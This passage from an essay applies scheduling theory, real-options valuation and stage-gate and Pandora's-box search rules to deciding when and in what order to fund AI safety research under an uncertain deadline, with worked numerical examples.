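The doubling schedule repeats a single task. *Universal Sequencing on an Unreliable Machine* (Epstein, Levin and colleagues, 2012) considers a list of different jobs and looks for one order that works reasonably well whatever happens to the machine. The machine may slow down, speed up or break down for a while, and an interrupted job later resumes where it stopped.

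Each job j has a weight wⱼ and finishes at time Cⱼ. The total penalty for an order is the sum of wⱼ·f(Cⱼ) over all jobs, where f never decreases over time. Epstein and colleagues proved that a single order can always keep this total below four times the minimum for a planner who knew the machine's behaviour in advance. Choosing the order partly at random reduces the factor to e, about 2.72, on average, and neither factor can be improved.

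The method builds the list from the end. Among sets of jobs with a total weight of at most 1, it finds the set that takes the most time and puts it last. It repeats this with limits of 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time placing the new jobs in front. Slow jobs of little importance therefore end up at the back.

The theorem limits the weight of unfinished jobs to less than four times the minimum at every moment. It does not guarantee that a team will have finished at least a quarter of the achievable value when the deadline comes. If even the best order would leave 30% of the total weight unfinished, the limit is 120% of the total, so a team that had finished nothing would still be within it.

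In the previous section's example, project Q takes one year and is worth 2, and project D takes five years and is worth 12. If the deadline comes after five years, doing D first leaves work worth 2 unfinished, while doing Q first leaves work worth 12, six times as much. Only doing D first meets the guarantee. But if the deadline comes after three years, doing D first will have produced nothing, while doing Q first will have produced 2.

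Finished value is harder to guarantee. *Packing a Knapsack of Unknown Capacity* (Disser, Klimm and colleagues, 2013) gives an order that always packs at least half of the best possible value, but the packer may discard an item that does not fit and try a smaller one. A research team cannot do this, because it learns that a project does not fit only when the deadline cuts it off. The paper also reports that if packing stops at the first item that does not fit, there may be no order that guarantees a fixed fraction of the best possible value. Q and D also illustrate this. If D were worth 200, doing Q first could yield as little as 1% of the best possible value, and doing D first could still yield nothing. The team would need either a forecast of the deadline or a way to divide D into smaller useful pieces.

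Epstein and colleagues' guarantee also fails when some jobs cannot start until later, and the best factor any schedule can achieve then grows with the number of jobs. Safety research has many such jobs, since some experiments need models that do not exist yet.

### Research projects of growing length

These results all concern computers and machines. None of the papers applies them to research programmes, so any implications for AI safety research are drawn by analogy.

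A natural way to plan for an unknown deadline is to run a series of increasingly long projects, each of which ends with something other people can use. A team that studies deception in models might spend three months on a test for one form of it, six months on a broader set of tests, a year explaining why one model deceives, and two years on an explanation that covers many models. These projects end after 3, 9, 21 and 45 months. If the deadline comes after three years, the team has its tests and the one-year explanation, and loses 15 months of work on the last project. If it had started with a four-year project, it would have nothing finished. Some AI laboratories similarly say they want their safety work to provide mitigations that are ready at any time.

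More teams on the same problem improve the guarantee, because they can stagger their projects so that one team has always finished something fairly recently. López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel (2014), in *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving*, found the best possible ratio for any number of problems and processors. The ratio is 2.6 for two processors on one problem and 1.9 for four. A single processor that divides its time between two problems can guarantee a ratio of only 6.75 relative to one that knew both the deadline and which answer the user would want.

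### Where research differs from a computer run

In the theory, each run starts from nothing, but a research team keeps most of what it has learned. If it keeps everything, each finished project builds on all the earlier work, and the worst ratio for doubling falls from nearly 4 to a little over 2. Just before month 45, for example, the team in the example above has finished 21 months of work.

Cumulative research favours project lengths that grow more slowly than doubling, as long as making the results usable takes little time. If each project extended the total time by only half, the ratio would be about 1.5. But if testing, documenting and releasing results takes a month, a team with three-month projects spends a third of its time on that.

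*Incremental Submodular Maximization* (Bienkowski, Blikstad and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that is closer to cumulative research. The planner adds equal-sized pieces one at a time, and each piece contributes less the more there is already. The motivating example is large infrastructure projects that must be useful long before completion. If the planner always adds the most valuable next piece, the total value at every stopping point is at most 37% below the best possible with that many pieces (a factor of 1.582). The paper gives an order that reduces the maximum loss to 27% (a factor of 1.373) and proves that no deterministic method can guarantee a factor below 1.25. Finding that order requires knowing the best selection of every size, so the simple rule is probably more practical for research.

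A collection of tests fits this model fairly well, since the tenth test for deception will usually catch fewer new cases than the first. The parts of a theory often don't fit it, because they may be worth little until someone combines them. Bernstein, Disser and colleagues (2017), in *General Bounds for Incremental Maximization*, showed that in such cases always taking the most valuable next piece can be arbitrarily bad. A large class of these problems still has an order within a factor of 2.618 of the best, but finding it requires planning for whole groups of pieces.

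The theory also measures a run by its length. A project a quarter as long produces a sixteenth of the value if the value of research grows with the square of a project's length, and half the value if it grows with the square root. Doubling gives the best guarantee in both cases, but the guarantee is worth very little in the first.

The analogy is weakest for problems that need a minimum length of unbroken work. Suppose a problem yields nothing until a team has spent five unbroken years on it, and shorter projects don't help. A team that starts with a three-month project and doubles the length each time will begin its first long enough project after 7.75 years and succeed after 12.75. On Ord's forecast, its chance of succeeding in time is about 49%, compared with 80% if it starts on the problem directly. On Greenblatt's forecast, the chance is 17% compared with 50%, if the hazard rate stays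 constant. A team that knows the problem needs five years should start on it directly, if the problem is worth attempting at those odds.

Often nobody knows the minimum. Doubling then has a different justification, from a problem called online bidding. A player makes higher and higher bids until one reaches a hidden threshold, and pays for all of them. If each bid is double the last, the total is always less than four times the threshold. Similarly, a team that makes each project twice the size of the last will spend less than four times the unknown minimum by the time it succeeds.

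An estimate of the minimum effort needed can help considerably. *The Pareto Frontier of Randomized Learning-Augmented Online Bidding* (Degryse, Zaakour and colleagues, 2026) gives the best trade-off for partly random plans. By its formula, a plan that uses at most four times the minimum on average, however wrong the estimate, uses only about 1.2 times the minimum if the estimate is right. The best plan without randomness uses twice the minimum in that case. These limits on wasted effort don't guarantee that a plan will finish before the deadline, even if it uses only 1.2 times the minimum.

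## Real options: when to wait and when to start

The plans described so far all have a team start work immediately and differ only in what it works on. A team can also delay a large project until it knows more. In a year it may be clear whether developers still build models the way the project assumes, or whether another group has already solved the problem. Economists use real-options valuation to work out how much the ability to wait for such news is worth. A deadline makes waiting less valuable, and some kinds of uncertainty give no reason to wait.

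### What the ability to wait is worth

The usual test of an investment is its net present value, which is the expected benefits, discounted to today, minus the cost. A firm goes ahead if the result is positive. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) shows how this test can mislead, using the example of a factory that makes one widget a year forever. The factory costs $800, which the firm cannot recover. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there.

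At an interest rate of 10%, the income from a factory built today is worth $1,100, so the net present value is $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected net present value is $386 in today's money. The firm should therefore wait, and the option to wait is worth $86.

This result holds only under two conditions. The firm must be unable to recover the cost of the factory, since otherwise it could build now and sell if the price fell. It must also still be able to build next year. If it had to choose between now and never, it should build now. With a deadline, the second condition may not hold. In Pindyck's example, the firm should stop waiting if it has more than about a 22% chance of losing the opportunity during the year, because a 78% chance of the $386 from waiting is worth about $300, the value of building now.

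A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to do something with a project later. The widget firm has an option to defer. A team that has built a small set of tests has an option to expand it if developers start to use it. Researchers whose skills apply to two AI model designs have an option to switch to whichever one developers choose. Most projects also include an option to abandon them, which can justify starting a project that looks too expensive to complete.

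The EA Forum's entry on option value explains that people use the term for two different quantities. Quasi-option value is what a decision-maker who waits gains by learning something before deciding. The entry defines real option value as the value of waiting minus the value of going ahead now, so only real option value determines whether to wait.

Suppose the factory cost $620. Building now would be worth $480. Waiting a year would be worth $436 if the firm then built whatever the price, and $468 if it built only after a rise. The $32 difference is the quasi-option value, but waiting is still worth $12 less than building now. A funder who argues for delay because "we will know more next year" has shown that the quasi-option value is positive, but not that it is large enough to justify waiting.

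### How far worth must exceed cost

In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) worked out when a firm should stop waiting if news arrives continuously. The firm can pay a fixed cost F at any time to receive a project with present value V, and it cannot undo the investment. V follows geometric Brownian motion, a random path whose percentage changes have a constant average and a constant spread. The spread over a year is the volatility, σ.

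The firm faces the same problem at every date except for the current level of V, so its best policy is to invest when V first reaches some fixed level C. If V is below C today, $1 received at that moment has an expected present value of (V/C)^b, where b is the positive solution of

½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0.

Here r is the interest rate and δ is the payout rate, the return the firm gives up each year by not having the project in place. The average growth rate of V is r − δ.

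The opportunity is therefore worth (C − F)(V/C)^b. A higher C brings a larger profit, but later and with less certainty. The expression is greatest when

C = F × b/(b − 1).

With a volatility of 0.3 and both rates at 0.04, b is 1.57, and the firm should wait until the project is worth 2.76 times its cost. McDonald and Siegel report a threshold of twice the cost for parameters they considered reasonable.

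The inputs all have rough counterparts in research:

| Input | For a firm | For a safety research project |
|---|---|---|
| F | Cost of building | Salaries and computing, plus whatever else the researchers could have achieved |
| V | Present worth of the income | Expected benefit of starting now, after allowing for the chance of finishing too late |
| σ | Spread of yearly changes in V | How much a year's outside news typically changes the estimate of V |
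| r | Interest rate | The funder's ordinary discount rate |
| δ | Income lost by waiting | Benefit lost by waiting, such as later work that could have built on the results |

### Adding the deadline

McDonald and Siegel also considered a project whose worth can suddenly drop to zero, which ends the opportunity at an unknown date. If this happens at a constant hazard rate h, the hazard simply adds to the discount rate, as it did in the ordering rule. The equation for b becomes

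½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − (r + h) = 0.

The next table keeps volatility at 0.3 and both rates at 0.04. The third column gives the hurdle, the ratio of worth to cost at which the team should start. V already accounts for the chance that the deadline comes while the team is working, so the last two columns show how much the project would have to be worth if there were no deadline.

| Hazard per year | b | Hurdle, V/F | No-deadline worth needed, one-year project | No-deadline worth needed, five-year project |
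|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.57 | 2.76 | 2.76 | 2.76 |
| 0.045 (Ord) | 1.96 | 2.04 | 2.13 | 2.55 |
| 0.139 (Greenblatt) | 2.56 | 1.64 | 1.89 | 3.29 |
| 0.2 | 2.86 | 1.54 | 1.88 | 4.18 |
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 1.33 | 2.20 | 16.2 |

The hurdle falls from 2.76 without a deadline to 1.54 at a hazard of 0.2. But a five-year project becomes harder to justify at the higher hazards, because its chance of finishing in time falls faster than the hurdle does. On Greenblatt's figures, a team should start a five-year project now if it would be worth at least 3.3 times its cost with no deadline. Between 2 and 3.3 times, the project is worth more than it costs even allowing for the deadline, but the team should still wait for better news. A near deadline is therefore a reason to hurry only with work that can still finish in time.

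Starting slightly too early also becomes a much smaller mistake. Take a project with a V of 1.5 times its cost, which is below the hurdle both with no deadline and at a hazard of 0.2. With no deadline, the opportunity is worth 0.68 times the cost if the team waits until V reaches the hurdle and 0.50 if it starts now. At a hazard of 0.2, the figures are 0.501 and 0.500. Waiting too long is a bigger mistake. At the same hazard, if V is twice the cost, delaying the project for a year whatever happens loses about a fifth of its net value.

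All this assumes that a higher hazard doesn't change the growth rate of V. McDonald and Siegel point out that stock options behave differently. Investors will hold a stock that may become worthless only if its price grows faster until then, and this faster growth makes a call option on the stock (a right to buy it later at a set price) more valuable. A research project has no investors to compensate, so a closer deadline need not make its value grow faster.

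A project could also be worth more if it starts next year, because next year's models may resemble the dangerous ones more closely than today's do. If its worth grew by 5% a year, the hurdle would rise from 1.54 to 1.80 at a hazard of 0.2, and from 2.04 to about 4.1 at Ord's hazard. If its worth fell by 5% a year, the hurdles would drop to 1.39 and 1.56 instead. Someone with fairly long timelines therefore needs to judge whether a project is becoming more or less relevant, and that judgment could matter more than the exact hazard.

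Rivalry can also remove the value of waiting. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, where the first to deploy takes everything. A catastrophe would hurt both states whichever caused it, so fearing it gives neither a reason to hold back, and both deploy too early. Safety researchers have less reason to race. A group that publishes a method second loses some credit, but everyone can still use the first group's method.

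### When a team can learn only by starting

Unlike the firm in McDonald and Siegel's model, a research team often won't learn while it waits, because it most wants to know how hard the problem is and can find out only by working on it. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, calls this technical uncertainty and shows that it favours starting early.

In his example, the first phase of a project costs $1 and has a 50% chance of completing it. Otherwise, a second phase costing $4 is needed. The finished project is worth $2.80. The expected cost of finishing it is $3, so committing to the whole project has a negative net present value. But the firm can stop after the first phase if the second is needed. It then pays $1 for a 50% chance of $2.80, an average net gain of $0.40. The firm would learn nothing by waiting about whether the second phase is necessary. With Greenblatt's hazard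 added, a year's delay would cut the expected gain from $0.40 to $0.35.

Pindyck's full model lets the expected cost of completion change at random as the work proceeds. If the standard deviation of the total cost is half the expected cost, a firm that does not discount the future should be willing to start even when the expected cost is 20% more than the finished project is worth. If the standard deviation equals the expected cost, the firm should be willing to start even at 50% more. Estimates of the effort needed to develop a theory of how models come to deceive could easily be that uncertain.

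Costs can also change whether or not the firm is working. Pindyck calls this input cost uncertainty, and it has the opposite effect: it makes waiting more attractive. Suppose a project worth $3.20 costs $3 now, and the cost will move to $2 or $4 next period with equal chances. Starting now gains $0.20. Waiting gains $0.60 on average, because the firm can drop the project if the cost rises. The firm should therefore wait unless the chance of losing the opportunity in the meantime is more than two-thirds. Safety researchers face the same issue if AI may soon make research much cheaper.

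Outside uncertainty has a stronger effect than technical uncertainty in most of Pindyck's calculations. Without either kind, a firm should start a project that will be worth 10 when finished if its expected cost is below 8.9, given an interest rate of 5% and spending of at most 2 a year. Technical uncertainty with a standard deviation equal to the expected cost raises that limit to 13.8. Outside uncertainty, with yearly cost changes of about 20%, lowers it to 4.9, and the two together lower it to 7.6.

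For example, Pindyck estimates that in 1982 a kilowatt of American nuclear capacity was worth $2,000 and cost $1,435 on average to build. If engineering difficulty had been the only unknown, most plants would have been worth building. But safety regulations kept changing in ways that no utility could predict. Under his lower estimate of that uncertainty, most utilities would have done better to wait. Under his higher estimate, some should have stopped work on plants that were almost 40% complete.

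Pindyck says technical uncertainty is likely to dominate in research and development. That seems right for much of the theoretical work in AI safety, such as agent foundations, which seeks a mathematical account of goal-directed systems. Such work depends little on which models developers build next. Pindyck's claim seems less right for a project to explain the internal workings of one model design, because developers may abandon the design while the team waits, and the team would learn this without spending anything. It can therefore make sense to start one project now and wait on another, even when their prospects are equally uncertain.

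### Projects that take years to complete

A long project can favor either waiting or starting, depending mainly on what the team can do after it has begun. Majd and Pindyck (1985), in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, studied a firm that can spend only so much a year on a project but can stop at any point and resume later without losing what it has built. Each year's spending buys an option to continue. The firm should require a higher project value before starting than it would if it could build instantly, because construction delays the income and the project's value may fall before any income arrives.

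Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange reached a different result in 1996. In their model, a firm must wait a fixed time between starting a project and earning anything from it, and more uncertainty about prices can make it start sooner. If the firm waits for a high price before building, it will miss several years of that price. Starting early lets it be ready, and if the price collapses, it can abandon the project and avoid the remaining costs. Bigger price swings therefore increase what the firm could miss by waiting, while the right to abandon limits its losses. Jeon notes in *Time-to-Build, Regulation, and Investment* (2024) that the result depends on the right to abandon.

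More uncertainty can bring investment forward only if the lag is long. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electric utility deciding when to add power plants. If a plant takes a year to build, more uncertainty about demand leads the utility to postpone construction. If it takes eight years, uncertainty has much less influence and can bring construction slightly forward. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) solves a modified version of the 1996 model and finds that even with a long lag, only moderate increases in uncertainty speed up investment, while large ones slow it down again.

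The evidence from real firms is mixed. Jeon reports that most studies find less investment when uncertainty is high. An exception is Marmer and Slade's 2018 study of American copper mines, which found that uncertainty encouraged investment in projects with long construction times. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that decisions at Canadian copper mines fitted option theory and contradicted the net present value rule. None of these studies involves research projects, but they suggest that managers respond to the value of waiting and that long lags can change how they respond.

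Bar-Ilan and Strange's model seems to fit safety research better than Majd and Pindyck's. A funder can usually end a five-year project after two years and save the other three years' salaries, but cannot expect to resume it later with the same people. Suppose developers might adopt a new model design. A team that starts studying it now could have results by the time developers need them, and would lose only the work done so far if developers reject the design. The case for starting is strongest when the first stage is cheap and the later stages take a long time.

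Uncertainty about how long a project will take also favours starting early. *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build* (Jeon and Nishihara, 2025) shows that a firm should accept a lower hurdle for a project of uncertain length than for one that always takes the average time. The same effect moved projects of uncertain length up the list in the ordering rule. At Greenblatt's hazard, a project that is equally likely to take two or eight years has a 54% chance of finishing before the deadline, compared with 50% for one that always takes five years. A project that always takes 4.4 years would have the same 54% chance.

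### Does the method suit safety research?

The most basic objection is that option pricing in finance relies on trade, and nobody can buy or sell the value of a safety result. Pindyck derives the widget firm's $386 a second time by combining the investment opportunity with a sale of 8.5 borrowed widgets, so that the total value is the same whether the price rises or falls. Because this combination is riskless, it must earn the riskless interest rate, which determines the value of the opportunity. No one could construct such a combination for a theory of deception in models.

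When no traded asset tracks the risk, Pindyck's alternative is dynamic programming, in which the planner calculates the expected value of each strategy and chooses the best. The planner then has to choose a discount rate without market prices as a guide. The choice of rate matters less when the deadline is expected soon. With the growth rate of V still at zero, raising the discount rate from 4% to 8% lowers the hurdle from 2.76 to 2.08 if there is no deadline, but only from 1.54 to 1.49 at a hazard of 0.2.

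Volatility is a more serious problem. A firm can estimate it from past prices, but a research project has no price history. One funder's estimate of a project's worth may change by 10% in a year while another's doubles. The next table shows the hurdle for three volatilities, again with both rates at 0.04.

| Volatility | No deadline | h = 0.045 | h = 0.2 | h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.42 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
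| 0.3 | 2.76 | 2.04 | 1.54 | 1.33 |
| 0.6 | 6.34 | 3.86 | 2.32 | 1.77 |

With no deadline, the hurdle ranges from 1.4 to 6.3, which is too wide to be useful. At a hazard of 0.5, it lies between 1.1 and 1.8, whatever the volatility. A planner with short timelines can therefore start anything worth about twice its cost without a good estimate of volatility. On Ord's forecast, a planner can conclude little more from the formula than that a project should wait if it barely covers its cost.

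A planner who doesn't know the probabilities might prepare for the worst plausible ones. Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, found that this caution can favour either starting or waiting. With her parameters, an investor who expects a project's value to grow by 10% a year should wait until it is 2.35 times the cost. An investor who fears that it may shrink by 10% a year should start at 1.16 times the cost, because waiting looks unattractive. But if the payoff arrives ten years after the decision, the fear of shrinkage also applies to those ten years, and the required multiple rises to 3.15.

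Skilled teams are also hard to pause, because researchers who lose their funding take other jobs and take much of their knowledge of the project with them. Pindyck observes that the costs of hiring and training make even ordinary employment partly irreversible. This gives a funder reason to set a higher hurdle for creating a new team, and also to keep an existing team together when news is bad, because disbanding it is irreversible too. McDonald and Siegel apply the same mathematics to scrapping a project and find that the owner should wait until scrapping is better by some margin.

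The final difficulty is that waiting may reveal more about the deadline. Suppose a planner gives even odds to annual hazards of 0.5 and 0.045, and a five-year project would be worth five times its cost if there were no deadline. Starting now has an expected net value of 1.20 times the cost. If the planner could learn for certain within a year which hazard was right, waiting would raise that value to 1.43, because the planner would not pay for the project if the hazard were 0.5, when it would almost certainly finish too late.

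Real news about the deadline is much less decisive. Forecasters still disagreed widely after METR's November report on Anthropic. Such news is also mainly useful for cancelling long projects. A funder who delayed a three-year project until forecasts became clearer, and then accepted the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, would have learned that the project should have started years earlier. Waiting can save money if the deadline turns out to be near, but the funder cannot recover the lost time.

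Two of the method's main results hold without precise inputs. A higher hazard lowers the hurdle at any level of volatility, provided the project's growth rate does not change with the hazard. A team also gains nothing by waiting for information that only the work can produce, however large the technical uncertainty. The effect of long lags does depend on the inputs, and even its direction varies with the length of the lag and the amount of uncertainty. A funder can still use the method by asking what specific news a delay would bring, whether it would arrive without any work on the project, and whether it would come early enough to change the decision. If the funder cannot name any such news, a project that is worth more than its cost should start now, unless its value is expected to rise, or its cost to fall, enough to justify the delay.

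## Stage gates: when to continue and when to stop

A team that starts a project to find out whether it will work benefits from the answer only if the team is willing to stop, which people find difficult. Schmidt and Calantone showed in 1998 that managers tend to become strongly committed to innovative projects and often keep paying for them when they are failing. Many firms therefore decide at the outset when they will review a project and what it must have achieved by then. In safety research, such a review can make a deep programme worth starting when it otherwise would not be, unless the deadline is very close.

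### Cooper's stage-gate process

The best-known version of this practice is Robert Cooper's stage-gate process, developed in the 1980s for companies creating new products. The company splits a project into stages, and after each one, senior managers hold a meeting, called a gate, to decide whether to pay for the next.

Every gate has the same structure, according to the official description by Stage-Gate. The team summarises what it learned in the last stage. The managers then compare the project with criteria that apply to every project: strategic fit, competitive advantage, market attractiveness, technical feasibility, fit with the company's core skills, and financial reward against risk. They finish with one of four decisions, which Toolshero's *Stage Gate Process by Robert Cooper explained* defines roughly as follows:

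- Go: the project moves on to the next stage.
- Kill: the company ends the project at once.
- Hold: the project is not good enough to continue now, but the company may resume it later.
- Recycle: the project is good enough to continue if the team makes certain changes.

When there is a deadline, putting a programme on hold loses more value than it appears to. A one-year hold removes 14% of the programme's expected value at a hazard of 0.15 a year, and 39% at a hazard of 0.5. Managers who are unsure may still choose a hold because it spares them from cancelling a programme.

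*Perspective* (Cooper, 2008) objects to rigid uses of the stage-gate process and rejects the idea that it is linear or inflexible. More recently, PDMA's *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* argued that gates should "maximize learning velocity rather than optimize investment decisions", because AI now lets firms build and test prototypes in days instead of months. Learning quickly seems the more useful purpose for research under an unknown deadline, since a gate's value depends on how early it reveals something.

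### What a gate adds to a deep programme

Suppose a team can do quick work worth 1.5 a year, where each year's output counts only if the deadline has not come by the end of that year. It could instead spend four years on a deep programme, which is worth 30 if its central idea is sound and nothing otherwise. The idea has a 20% chance of being sound, and the team will find out whether it is sound in the first year. Without a deadline or a gate, each plan would have an expected value of 6 over four years.

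At a hazard of 0.15, the chances that the deadline has not come after one, two, three and four years are 0.861, 0.741, 0.638 and 0.549. The plans then have these expected values:

- Quick work: 1.5 × (0.861 + 0.741 + 0.638 + 0.549) = 4.18
- Deep programme without a gate: 0.2 × 30 × 0.549 = 3.29
- Deep programme with a gate: 3.29 + 0.8 × 1.5 × (0.741 + 0.638 + 0.549) = 5.61

In the gated plan, the team switches to quick work for the last three years if the idea proves unsound. Being able to abandon the programme is worth 2.31, the difference between the last two figures.

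| Plan | No deadline | Hazard 0.15 | Hazard 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick work for four years | 6.00 | 4.18 | 2.00 |
| Deep programme, no gate | 6.00 | 3.29 | 0.81 |
| Deep programme, gate after one year | 9.60 | 5.61 | 1.68 |

At a hazard of 0.5, the gate still doubles the value of the deep programme, but quick work is worth more. Even a sound programme has only a 14% chance of finishing in time, and the test uses up the first year, when quick results are most likely to be useful. The two plans are equally valuable at a hazard of about 0.375, or a 31% chance that the deadline comes within a year. Greenblatt's March forecast is well below that level, while the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues is above it, at least until the end of 2027.

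The test also has to come early. At a hazard of 0.15, the gated plan is worth 4.72 if the answer arrives after two years and 3.95 if it arrives after three, which is less than quick work. Drug companies often face this problem because the most informative trials are large and come late. Pfizer had invested $800 million in torcetrapib, a heart drug, before a trial showed in 2006 that it increased the risk of death. The company stopped development quickly, but stopping so late saved little money.

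A review is of little use without new information. Suppose the team began the deep programme without any test and meets after a year to reconsider. At a hazard of 0.15, the remaining three years are worth 3.83 if it continues and 3.36 if it switches to quick work, so it should continue, even though it would have done better not to start. The year already spent matters to this choice only because it brought the programme closer to completion.

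The same calculation gives a pass mark for the gate. With three years left, the team should continue if the idea has more than an 18% chance of being sound. At a hazard of 0.5, the pass mark rises to 27%. A team can therefore fix the test in advance but should recalculate the pass mark at the gate if forecasts have changed.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, derived the minimum expected payoff that justifies continuing a project under continuous review. They assume that the work pays off only when complete, and that uncertainty about the payoff shrinks in proportion to the expected remaining cost. If the standard deviation of the payoff is half the remaining cost, the team should continue as long as the expected payoff is at least 79% of that cost. If the standard deviation equals the remaining cost, 30% is enough. Their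 formula includes no deadline, so it is too lenient for a long programme when the deadline has a high chance of arriving in any given year.

### Which uncertainty to test first

Most programmes rest on several assumptions, and the team has to choose which to test in the first year. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommends starting with whatever is most informative per unit of time. People like to begin with the parts they know how to do, but if a later part proves impossible, the whole plan has to change and the early work is usually wasted. Starting with the hardest part can also be wrong, since it may take a very long time.

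In one of his examples, two tasks must both succeed. The easy one takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, and the hard one takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. If the researcher starts with the easy task, there is a 10% chance that it fails and the four-hour task can be skipped, which saves 24 minutes on average. Starting with the hard task gives a 60% chance of skipping the 30-minute task, which saves only 18 minutes on average, so the easy task should come first.

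That calculation assumes that a failure becomes apparent only at the end of a task. If a failure is equally likely to become apparent at any moment while the work continues, the researcher should compare failure rates, ln(1/p)/T, where p is the chance of success and T is the time required. The easy task has a rate of 0.21 an hour and the hard task 0.23, so the hard task should now come first by a small margin.

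When failures show only at the end, the best order for the tasks is by (1 − p)/T, the chance of failure divided by the time required, highest first. This follows from the neighbour swap in the ordering rule, so the researcher doesn't have to compare every possible order, the step that Steinhardt says makes the time-saved method unmanageable with many tasks.

Finding a quick check for each part before doing any of them fully, which Steinhardt calls de-risking, may bring a larger gain. Someone who plans to train a model on a large and awkward dataset can first download and inspect a few thousand examples. A researcher can also measure the whole system's performance ceiling by replacing a difficult component with an idealized version, for instance one that uses information that will not be available in practice. If the system performs badly even then, building the real component is pointless.

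Steinhardt reports finishing a project every four months after adopting this approach, having made little progress for over a year before. This is one person's experience, and he says other changes contributed. He also cautions that an experiment may try only 0.1% of the ways to carry out an idea, so its failure is weak evidence against the idea. A gate that stops a programme because one experiment failed could therefore discard a sound one. In the worked example, however, at a hazard of 0.15, the gated plan would still beat quick work even if the test wrongly rejected half of all sound programmes, as long as it rejected every unsound one.

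### Weitzman's rule for rival projects

Steinhardt's tasks must all succeed, but a funder often has several agendas that aim at the same goal and needs only one to work. Weitzman (1979) solved a version of this problem, which he called Pandora's problem, in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. Each project is a closed box. Opening it takes money and time and reveals a reward, and at the end the searcher keeps only the best reward found.

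Weitzman's example has two technologies for making the same product. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha is worth 55.5 on its own and omega only 19.7. The firm should still develop omega first, because that order is worth 56.3, while starting with alpha is worth 55.9.

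The reason is that a success with omega would end the search, and a failure leaves alpha still available. Weitzman gives each project a reservation price, the certain reward that would be exactly as good as being allowed to try the project. Without discounting, the reservation price z of a project with cost c and uncertain reward v solves

c = E[max(v − z, 0)].

For alpha, 15 = 0.5 × (100 − z), so the reservation price z is 70. For omega, 20 = 0.2 × (240 − z), so z is 140, as Beyhaghi and Cai (2023) also calculate in *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem*. Including interest and the different development times lowers the reservation prices to 55.8 for alpha and 58.0 for omega. The searcher should try projects in order of reservation price, highest first, and stop when the best reward so far is higher than the reservation price of every project left.

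Only rewards above z affect the price, so a project's bad outcomes do not count against trying it early. Risky projects therefore tend to come first. If every project offers the same reward for success, the rule is to start with the one that has the highest chance of success per dollar.

As in the ordering rule, a constant hazard can replace the interest rate, as long as the team cannot use any result until it stops searching. With no interest, omega goes first at Ord's hazard of 0.045, and alpha goes first at Greenblatt's 0.139. The order switches at about 0.10 because a higher hazard reduces the value of omega, the longer project, by more.

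### Where partial results and deadlines break the rule

Weitzman warned that the rule might fail if the searcher could collect part of a reward before the search ended. In his example, the margin in favour of omega is only 0.4. If alpha, once developed, saved an extra 2 while the firm worked on omega, the firm should develop alpha first. Safety research often resembles this case because much of it can produce partial results.

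Olszewski and Weber (2015) show in *A more general Pandora's rule?* that the rule is optimal for all costs and reward distributions only if each result other than the best adds an amount that depends on its own size alone. Tests that catch some of the same cases of deception break this condition. The rule can still be optimal in special cases. If every success has the same size and each adds less than the last, the team should work in order of cost divided by chance of success, lowest first, and stop when the next ratio exceeds what one more success would add.

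Gates complicate the choice further because a team may have to complete a first stage of little value to reach a valuable second one. *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (Boodaghians et al., 2020) gives the example of a research funder choosing between a long, fairly safe line of work and a short, risky one. Weitzman's original prices no longer identify the best plan here, but if each stage follows from a single earlier stage, the funder can calculate a new price for each stage that accounts for the later stages it leads to. If a stage can be reached by several routes, finding even a nearly optimal plan is NP-hard.

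Separate deadlines for each project can make the original rule almost worthless. In October 2026, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines*, gave an example with two boxes. With one choice of numbers, it looks like this:

| Box | Cost | Reward | Can be opened in | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 100 with a 1% chance, otherwise 1 | Round 1 only | 1.00 |
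| 2 | 0.9899 | 100 with a 1% chance, otherwise 0 | Round 1 or 2 | 1.01 |

Following Weitzman's rule means opening box 2 first, because its reservation price is slightly higher. Box 1 then expires, and the expected gain is 0.01. Opening box 1 first and keeping whatever it contains gains 1 on average. The rule does worse here because reservation prices do not account for an option being about to expire.

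Qin and colleagues also found a simple policy that guarantees at least half of the best possible expected gain, up from about a quarter in earlier work. The searcher chooses in advance which boxes to open and in what order, respecting their deadlines, and accepts the first reward above a certain threshold. They also proved that no policy with a fixed order can guarantee more than about 78% of the best possible expected gain, even if all the boxes have the same deadline. Under a deadline, then, the choice of the next project should sometimes depend on what the last one revealed, which is never necessary in Weitzman's original problem.

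These deadlines are known in advance, so the result applies best to work with a fixed window, such as a chance to study a model before its developer withdraws it. It is less useful when the deadline is unknown. A funder choosing among a handful of agendas can calculate the value of each possible plan directly, as in the four-year example.

### Evidence from companies

Stage gates are common, but there is little evidence that they help companies. *Best Practices in the Idea‐to‐Launch*, a study of 211 businesses, looked for practices that distinguish top performers from the rest, but it acknowledges little hard evidence about which governance structure works best. This kind of comparison also cannot separate the effects of good gates from those of good managers.

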